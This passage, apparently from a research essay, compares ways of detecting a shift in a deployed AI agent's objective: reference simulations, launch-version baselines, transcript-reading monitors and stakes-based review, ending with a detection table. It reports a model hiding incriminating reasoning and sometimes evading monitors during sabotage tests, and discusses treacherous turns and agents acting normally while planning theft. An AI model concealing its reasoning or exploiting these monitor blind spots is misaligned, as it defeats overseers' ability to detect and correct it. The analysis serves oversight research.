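Narrow and repetitive tasks make the fourth premise easier to defend. At the photo step, a monitor detects a rise in immediate refunds from 1% to 10% after about 96 claims. In research work, the reference might be wrong at 30% of the agent's steps, and the same 9-percentage-point rise would then take about 750 steps to detect with the same false-alarm limit. Narrow work also has fewer innocent reasons to change, and the shop probably knows when each one occurred. A company with a general-purpose agent could get some of this benefit by separately monitoring the agent's routine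 work, such as payments and access to passwords.

Using several different references can help distinguish a faulty update from a misleading history, but a better model and a model with a different objective can both differ from the launch version in the same way.

The fifth premise therefore depends on the reviewers, and reviewing a capable agent can be a lot of work. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board. The investigators relied on AI to read them and spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis, but still had doubts about whether the AI was accurately reporting what the agents had done. If the reviewing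 model resembles the agent, the problem of shared errors arises again at this last step.

Review by stakes avoids part of this difficulty. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for the company's most serious alerts about its own models. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They don't have to establish what the model was aiming at before stopping it. Similarly, the shop's reviewer can refuse a $1,200 refund without any theory about the agent's objective.

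However, this gives up part of the original claim, because the shop may stop every harmful refund without ever learning whether the agent's objective changed. That is acceptable if the agent only ever handles refunds, but it is a serious gap if the shop is deciding whether to let the agent manage its bank account.

### Compared with monitors that read transcripts

The leading alternative in 2026 was to have AI systems monitor agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with four automated layers for monitoring the company's internal agents. Probes monitor the model's internal activity, a second model reviews the work, an investigative agent follows up, and another automated investigation takes place before any human response. According to the company's August account, the later stages check tool actions, the full sequence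 of activity and any available reasoning for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards.

Unlike a reference simulation, a monitor that reads a capable agent's reasoning doesn't have to predict brilliant work to recognize that it is harmless, and it may find a bad intention before any bad action. It also uses less computation than a full copy of the agent. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored, while a copy that reasons before every prediction would add about 100%.

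However, the agent's written reasoning may reveal too little. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers explicitly told Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol in OpenAI's alignment tests, but OpenAI still concluded that it needs auditing techniques that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

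A reference simulation could help because it can work from actions alone. An agent can leave its reasons out of the transcript, but it still has to issue the refund. The simulation also gives an expected action in cases that nobody has listed as a concern, such as the missing photo. However, an agent that acts as expected while planning a future theft would produce no mismatch, and only a monitor that can read its reasoning could find the plan. The two kinds of monitor would therefore work better together than either alone, though a sufficiently capable agent might defeat both.

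OpenAI has some of the tools for such a combination. *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists monitoring of internal deployments and deployment simulation separately. The simulation's forecasts could serve as a baseline for what the live monitors find, if the forecasts were accurate enough.

### Which reference could reveal which shift

The table separates measured verdicts from inferred ones. "Measured" means that researchers have tested the combination or a closely related case, such as altered model weights or reward hacking. None of those tests changed the objective of a deployed agent. The AUROC range comes from Polynomaly. The fault in the last column is calculator hacking, which Williams and colleagues found their audit would have caught before release. The row for conditional shifts, which includes the treacherous turn, has no measured verdict.

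| Type of shift | Current copy, same history | Launch version | Small predictor or trusted policy | Simulated deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Inferred: misses it if the copy gets the same update | Measured: detects altered weights | Inferred: detects it on narrow, repetitive tasks | Inferred: misses it until someone repeats the simulation |
| Gradual | Inferred: often misses it, because the shared history can sway the copy too | Inferred: detects it eventually, along with harmless changes | Measured in simulated agents: misses slow change if the baseline keeps adapting | Inferred: detects it only if someone repeats the simulation with long histories |
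| Conditional | Inferred: misses it, because the copy would turn too | Inferred: misses it if the launch version had the same hidden aim | Inferred: detects it once the condition occurs, not before | Inferred: misses it unless the simulation includes the condition convincingly |
| Present from the start | Inferred: misses it | Inferred: misses it | Measured: AUROC from 45% to 89%, depending on the task and score | Measured: would have found one fairly common fault before release |
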